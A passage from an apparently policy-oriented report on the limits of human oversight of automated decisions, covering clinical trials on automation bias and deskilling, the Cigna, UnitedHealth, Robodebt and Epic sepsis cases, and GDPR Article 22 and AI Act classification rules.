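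Laboratory figures therefore do not carry over to a bank or a ward, and it is unclear whether they understate or overstate the problem. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, which would make the figures too low. But researchers often choose difficult cases, where people rely on advice more, and participants know that a mistake will not hurt anyone, both of which could make the figures too high. The mix of cases also differs. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how such conditions affect breast radiologists, using a set of mammograms in which half came from women with cancer. In ordinary Swedish screening, radiologists find about five cancers in every 1,000 women.

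Laboratory cases can establish cause. Qazi and colleagues chose at random which doctors would see flawed advice, so they can attribute the difference between the groups to the advice. No hospital could ethically do that with real patients. Records of actual care are needed to measure how often clinicians make mistakes in practice and how many patients are harmed as a result.

### Losing the skill to check

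An overseer who relies on software for months may become worse at the task, an effect researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

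That is six fewer patients in every 100, a serious loss if the software caused it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use or avoid AI. Sánchez points out that the patients and other things about the clinics may have changed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. The rates before and afterwards did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. For experienced doctors, the three rates were 28.3%, 26.7%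 and 27.2%.

The two studies may both be right, because they measured doctors at different stages. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers counted what they found in patients examined without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when detection software was on, which would fit a habit of waiting for the prompt.

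A temporary loss of skill is still a problem for anyone who counts on staff as a backup. If the sepsis software fails, the nurses on duty will have been relying on it until then, as the Polish doctors had relied on theirs, and won't have had months to recover. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at catching the software's mistakes, which is the skill an overseer most needs.

The effect could be the opposite for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with detection software got better results in later examinations, although the study compared only six doctors.

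### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations showed which parts of an image had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations revealed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians saw the explanations, but their accuracy did not recover.

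Such pictures also seem to add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a map of the regions that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Sánchez suggests that explanations disappoint partly because most of them are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and they do not reproduce how the model reached it.

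Written reasoning did better in one large experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while the others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. The bare diagnosis added 5 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

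However, the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. That check leaves out many of the cases where advice mattered most, and another analysis, which adjusted for the model's correctness, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Even so, some of the 12 points probably came from the model's better answers rather than better checking.

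When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the diagnosis alone, the range was 25% to 31%. The comparison is rough because the model did not fail on the same cases in each format. Doctors often make ranked lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but this result does not support the idea that showing alternatives makes people more critical.

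One trial of confidence displays had encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a confidence rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

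Because the doctors saw both additions together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light's colour came from averaging the ratings of three language models from different families, so it was in effect a second opinion rather than just a display of ChatGPT's own confidence. Other models may detect errors that researchers have inserted more easily than errors the models would make themselves. If a bank checked its scores with a second model trained on the same past loans, both models might misjudge the same applicants, and the loan officer would see a green light.

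Another proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the output. Sánchez recommends this for medical training but says nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnosis. The idea is plausible, since someone who has already written "approve" will notice when the screen says "refuse". But it could also make people stick to a wrong first answer and dismiss a correct suggestion. It also saves no labour, because the officer has to work through each file unaided.

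The evidence on training is limited. Every doctor in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still misled them, so the course did not fully protect them. Because the trial had no untrained group for comparison, the course may have helped a great deal or not at all. The trial also did not test training in which overseers practice on a system's real failures and get feedback on each one.

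### When people and software do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. It also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

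Some of the strongest evidence for combining human judgment with AI comes from cancer screening. Sánchez reports that the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more. In a randomised colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used detection software, compared with 40.4% without it. Both trials show that AI helped doctors, but neither tested the software alone, so they cannot show whether the doctors improved on its performance.

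Results were very different when the task was open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. By Sánchez's account, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians had access to much better answers but made almost no use of them. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have stuck to their first impression or written poor prompts, but the study did not test either explanation.

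Sánchez proposes that the difference comes from how hard the advice is to check. Screening software points to a spot on the image, and a radiologist can decide within moments whether it matters. A language model offers a finished diagnosis, and checking it takes about as much reasoning as working it out from scratch, so someone who could reliably spot a wrong diagnosis would rarely need the model's help. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has yet varied the difficulty of checking while keeping the rest of the task the same.

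Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because software that pointed to spots on an image helped the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial but not the experienced ones. The results also depend on who is checking, and may differ between a trial and everyday work.

The sepsis alert falls between these two kinds of task. It concerns one patient and one condition, but to check it, staff have to examine the patient and often wait for blood tests. The loan score is closer to the finished diagnosis. It is a single number about something that may happen years later, and the officer can't confirm it by checking any one part of the file. If the bank refuses the loan, the officer will never learn whether the number was right.

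## Time, authority and incentives in deployed systems

In the experiments, researchers decided how long people had to check the software's advice, and nobody risked their job by disagreeing with it. In a company or public agency, managers set the caseload, decide who can overturn an output and choose what to reward. Four deployed systems show how much these choices affect human oversight, although the courts have yet to settle the facts in two of them.

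### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which listed the diagnoses Cigna accepted as grounds for each of a set of tests and treatments. When a claim paired a test or treatment with a diagnosis not listed for it, the software marked the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then had to sign the denial. Many US states require a doctor to review such denials, and regulators expect the doctor to read the patient's records and use medical judgment.

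ProPublica reported in 2023 that the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the files. Company documents recorded over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, or around 45 doctors working full time for those two months.

The doctors' signature was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the process required it for every denial. But the doctors had almost no epistemic access. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims did not even show the patient's gender.

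Proper review would also have undermined the system's purpose. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so on these figures the change would have saved money only without proper review.

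Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would rarely hear about a wrong denial. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld it. An outside reviewer overturned it after examining his records, seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It also disputed that its doctors reject claims without examining them.

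Patients sued Cigna, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors did decide, using the software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the reading that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that a doctor could not even oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds per claim.

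At that stage the judge had to take most of the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. The judge did examine evidence on one point, and found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had not been refused through PxDx. The case continues, and Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported on 30 October that the plaintiffs had asked to represent a class of 3 million people.

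### UnitedHealth's forecast and its staff targets

The dispute over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for older people. The software comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates, among other things, how long a patient recovering in a nursing facility will stay there, by comparing the patient with a database of earlier patients.

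The families of several patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's forecast in place of doctors to end coverage, which the company denies. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve further care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who review each patient's records and, according to the company, do not rely on nH Predict.

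Letting only doctors make the decision that might harm the patient is sensible in principle, but the forecast could affect the outcome even if no doctor ever looks at it. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use the forecast to help schedule their reviews of a patient's coverage. A shorter forecast may therefore bring an earlier review, and coverage can end at any review.

Coordinators may also have had a reason to stick to the forecast. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a commentary critical of the insurers, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator who could approve another week of care but risked discipline for doing so had little authority to disagree with the forecast.

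UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Senate investigators' figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The company said the investigators had mischaracterised its practices. The increase alone can't show how much the software contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

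HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the plaintiffs' best-known figure, a "90% error rate", to their claim that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But the small number of appeals is no evidence that the other denials were right.

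Later figures suggest that the problem goes beyond the software. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for nursing facility admission. According to PALTmed's summary (2026), 19 insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals, so the insurers reversed at least 17% of all denials. The reversal rate for requests that naviHealth had processed was 97%, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

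UnitedHealth says that by then coordinators had not used nH Predict for admission requests for a year, and that its doctors had never relied on it to deny them. If so, naviHealth's doctors were issuing denials without the forecast that were later overturned on appeal. Some appeals may have succeeded because of new paperwork, but that is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how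 it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the software. It does not have to produce the source code, which the court evidently considers less relevant than incentives to the question of who made the decisions.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Under the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action, and the case will be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

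### Robodebt: a scheme that removed the human check

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. The software divided the annual total evenly across the year and compared the result with what recipients had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, loses the job and claims benefits for the other six. The software spreads that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, including those in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. It then calculates a debt the person does not owe.

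Officers had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government instead wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the difference, sometimes for income from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the government kept the average. These interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

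Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals cancelled debts based on averaging, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor changed the scheme. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and illegal.

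Putting a human in the loop would not have been enough to prevent this. An officer whose job was to confirm the averaged figure would have approved unlawful debts. The earlier officers were useful because they collected evidence that the software lacked. The lawyers, senior officials and ministers who could have stopped the whole scheme were in place throughout.

### Epic's sepsis alerts and the time they take

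Hospital staff have full authority to dismiss a sepsis alert, but responding to the alerts can take more time than staff have. The independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model mentioned earlier, which Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, illustrates the burden using hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

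The software flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 183 of those involved sepsis that clinicians had not already treated promptly with antibiotics, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged stays to find each such case. If they had reassessed patients every time the score crossed the threshold, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours. At ten minutes each, those assessments would have taken about 18 hours.

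These figures are out of date, because in 2022 Epic released a second version with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. In a further study of the original model, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The software seems to have got much of its accuracy from signs that doctors already suspected an infection, which makes it a poor check on those doctors. Hospitals that use the newer version should test it the same way.

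Even the original model may have been useful where someone was assigned to respond to its warnings. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues sent the warnings to doctors and a pharmacist. Patients in that group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial can't separate the software's contribution from the pharmacist's, so a hospital that buys only the software can't assume it will get the same result.

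### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

Ben Green, a US researcher on technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies from several countries. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some insist that staff keep the discretion to override it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

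Green's first objection is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, for reasons like those the experiments suggest. The second is that an agency may want a system that is too unreliable or too controversial to run by itself, and can present it as safe by adding a human reviewer. If the reviewer is ineffective, the agency has justified using the system without protecting the public. When something goes wrong, the managers who bought the system and the company that built it can blame the employee who approved the output.

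Courts sometimes accept this kind of justification. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial reoffending score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. Cigna similarly argued that the doctor's signature showed that a doctor had decided. The California court refused to accept this defence, which suggests that judges can examine whether the doctor actually made the decision once someone sues.

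How much harm the requirement does depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the promise of human review persuades a reluctant agency to adopt a bad system, the public would be better off without that promise. If the agency would have adopted the system anyway, even a weak check may catch a few errors. Green's survey covers the text of policies, so it doesn't show which case is more common. Australia introduced Robodebt without relying on human review to justify it, which is some evidence that agencies would adopt such systems anyway.

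Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so shields the technology and the organisation behind it. One example in her 2019 paper is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots faced confusing readings and had to fly in a way they had seldom practised. Public accounts still focused on the pilots' mistakes.

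A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 also partly fits the pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the safety driver, who investigators found had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, which had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. The driver was at fault, but an operator who is at fault can still carry more than a fair share of the blame.

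In the insurance cases, patients have so far sued Cigna and UnitedHealth rather than the medical directors whose names appear on the denial letters. Under Robodebt, the burden fell on welfare recipients, who had to disprove debts that nobody had properly investigated.

### Justification, authority, quotas and the law

Green proposes that institutions justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject the system. This outside review is essential because internal legal review is not a reliable check. Cigna's legal department approved the idea behind PxDx, according to a former official who spoke to ProPublica, and the Australian government's lawyers objected to averaging to no effect. The procedure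 would be slow and costly for minor systems, so it makes most sense for those that can do serious harm.

Staff need protection when they disagree with a system already in use. UnitedHealth's rule that coordinators may approve care but not deny it would be a good starting point, as long as their pay and performance reviews did not depend on how closely they followed the forecast. Under the AI Act, deployers will also have to give overseers the necessary authority and support. An organisation could also let a second person review disagreements without treating disagreement as a fault. It would still need to check whether the overrides are right, because protected staff can make bad ones.

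Another proposal is a review quota, a limit on how many cases one person may decide in a day. At three minutes per claim and six hours of review a day, a medical director could handle 120 claims a day, or about 2,500 a month. One Cigna doctor denied roughly 60,000 in a month. Regulators can easily check compliance with a quota, and it forces an organisation to hire enough reviewers or automate less. However, a quota doesn't ensure that reviewers pay attention to each case, and the extra time helps little if they see only a diagnosis code.

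Lawmakers can also reserve the decision for a qualified person. California already had a rule that only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and the Cigna plaintiffs relied on it. SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, goes further by barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients, which would rule out ending someone's care just because similar patients had gone home by then.

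The older rule mainly specified who had to decide, so Cigna could argue that a batch signature was enough. SB 1120 also specifies what the clinician has to consider, which would make that argument much harder. But it sets no minimum review time and does not regulate staff targets. Federal law also limits its reach by overriding many state rules on Medicare Advantage and self-funded employer health plans. The patients in the UnitedHealth case have Medicare Advantage plans, so a law like California's might not have helped them.

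## When human involvement changes which European rules apply

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is broader than California's SB 1120, which covers one kind of decision in one industry. Since 2018, Article 22 has restricted decisions that software makes alone, so whether it applies depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision. Under the AI Act, a scoring system can be high-risk no matter how many people check its output. A bank that has a loan officer review its software's proposals may therefore avoid Article 22, but the review doesn't take the software out of the high-risk category.

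### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling someone's benefits has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by this right. Any software that handles personal data can count as automated processing, including a hand-written points table, which may fall outside the AI Act.

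A bank may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

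Human intervention on request reaches far fewer people than review before a decision. If applicants complained at the 5% rate Cigna expected of its patients, bank staff would look at 50 of every 1,000 refusals.

### What makes a review meaningful

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no influence on the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), quotes the joint guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

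The AP pays most attention to what the reviewer may take into account. Software might flag a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A person can spot either mistake, but only with the right information and permission to use it. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide which facts matter. It also describes an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to side with policyholders too often, which could undermine a review even if the reviewers have plenty of time and information.

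The draft doesn't treat human judgment as automatically better. People have their own biases and can find it hard to defend an impression against a number. In one example, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then begins to doubt this because software gave the candidate's cover letter a 9.

By this test, the loan officer takes the decision out of Article 22 if they read the file, can ask the applicant about a gap in income and can approve the loan despite the score. The front-desk staff in HIIG's study would not, because they had no authority over red cases. A rejection there could be solely automated even after the applicant had spent an hour with an adviser. The officer with 29 seconds per file is harder to classify because the guidelines set no minimum time, but the bank would struggle to show that anyone had considered all the relevant data.

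Uber had the same difficulty in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, in a case about four drivers who lost access to their accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes the case, drawing on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

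The burden was on Uber to prove that someone had reviewed the drivers' cases and that the review had some effect. A bank in the same position would need records of what its officers examined, because a log of clicks on "confirm" shows only that they were present.

In related cases the court ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to give drivers specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Without that information, a driver or a loan applicant may never find out that a decision falls under Article 22.

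### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

So far the bank has both calculated the score and made the decision. Many lenders instead buy scores from a credit agency, which can argue that it makes no decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that argument in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to meet their payment commitments, and sends the score to its business customers. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said the lender had made the decision. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against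 SCHUFA, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court first held that a score can be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and under its preamble a decision may include a "measure", so the Court read it broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. The process was clearly automated, since SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Court also held that the score significantly affected the applicant, although another company sent the refusal, because the Wiesbaden judges had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost every case.

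The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, Article 22 would not cover the agency, and the applicant could not ask the agency for the explanation that the GDPR requires for such decisions. The lender might have to give her one, but would generally not know how the agency had calculated the score. To close this gap, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. It added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

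SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. German law has a provision on credit scoring, but the Court expressed serious doubts that it was compatible with EU law and left that question to the Wiesbaden judges.

Under the judgment, when a bank buys its scores, a loan officer's signature is no longer enough to keep a score from counting as an automated decision. If officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants whom the agency scores above the 8% cut-off, the bank almost certainly draws strongly on the score, and the agency needs an exception. If they refuse 60, it is unclear whether the bank draws strongly on the score, because the Court set no figure.

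A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because an officer who reviews each file carefully and one who clicks "confirm" on nearly every file can produce much the same figure. If the system erred 5% of the time, the officer in the earlier example would change only about 49 of 1,000 outputs and so agree with the software about 95% of the time. The court did not explain how to tell the two apart. A bank could do so by recording which other facts its officers weighed and how often those facts changed the result.

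If the bank calculates the score itself, the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same way, because one organisation holds both the model and the file. The judgment's wording covers only scores sent to a third party. For an in-house score, the main question is still whether the officer's review is meaningful.

In its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

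### The proposal to relax Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both object that the change would move away from a general ban.

Much of the dispute concerns the word "necessary" in the contract exception. At present, if a person could make the decision just as effectively, that can count against the claim that automation was necessary. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* explains that, under the proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec conclude that the new wording would have strengthened Uber's position.

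The change would matter a great deal to lenders. A loan officer can nearly always make a lending decision, though more slowly than software, so a bank could hardly ever use the contract exception if "necessary" were read strictly. The proposed reading would let a bank refuse applicants by software alone and keep its officers for those who contest the result. The bank would then have less reason to pay people to sign decisions they barely read, which is an advantage. But applicants would have to notice the mistakes themselves, and in the insurance cases very few patients appealed.

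The member states have shown little interest in the change. They dropped it from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, listed the simplifications to the GDPR that were still in the text, and none concerned automated decisions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22 either.

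The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, and it must do so before talks with the Council can begin, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, so the Commission's wording could still return in some form. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

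### Why a reviewer does not make a system low-risk

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply these criteria. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

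Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to a passage of the draft quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report. This is because a loan score is used to assess creditworthiness whether the software or an officer sends the refusal. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues write in *AI Act Update* that software rating job candidates' suitability from their CVs is likewise high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

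Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the draft treats oversight as an Article 14 requirement for high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk category, the provider would no longer have to design for oversight, and the reason for the exemption would disappear.

The sepsis alert falls into the high-risk category as a product if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, even though a nurse examines every patient it flags. Under US law, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the basis for the software's recommendations can keep some products outside device regulation.

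### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It has to fit one of these descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
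- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the Annex III list.

Under the draft, these descriptions are exhaustive, and providers must read each one narrowly. A provider can't argue in general terms that its product is harmless. Data Protection Report gives the example of software that writes job advertisements. If it works from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, it may be performing a narrow procedural task, but if it works out the required qualifications itself, it is not.

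People's work can affect which rules apply, but only as evidence of what the software is for. If a recruiter has already chosen the qualifications, that helps show that the software only writes them up. Having a recruiter approve qualifications that the software chose would not have the same effect.

A system that would otherwise qualify for an exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. Patrick Sullivan, a compliance executive quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, says this matters "enormously" for credit decisions. Predicting whether someone will repay is a clear case of profiling, so a bank's credit-scoring system has almost no chance of an exemption.

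A program that copies figures from payslips into a form may also be exempt, because it resembles the draft's exempt example of a CV parser. But the bank can't avoid the rules by dividing its scoring system into small "preparatory" programs, because under the draft, connected systems are assessed as a whole if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

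If a supplier's terms forbid use in lending but its brochure shows the product ranking mortgage applicants, the product can still be high-risk despite the disclaimer. A bank that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants may itself take on a provider's duties.

But the type of loan can matter. Simon and colleagues report that the draft ties the credit category to essential services, which include bank accounts and mortgages but not premium credit cards. A system that scores applicants only for premium cards might fall outside the high-risk category, but an automatic refusal could still come under Article 22 if it significantly affected the applicant.

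### The status of the guidelines

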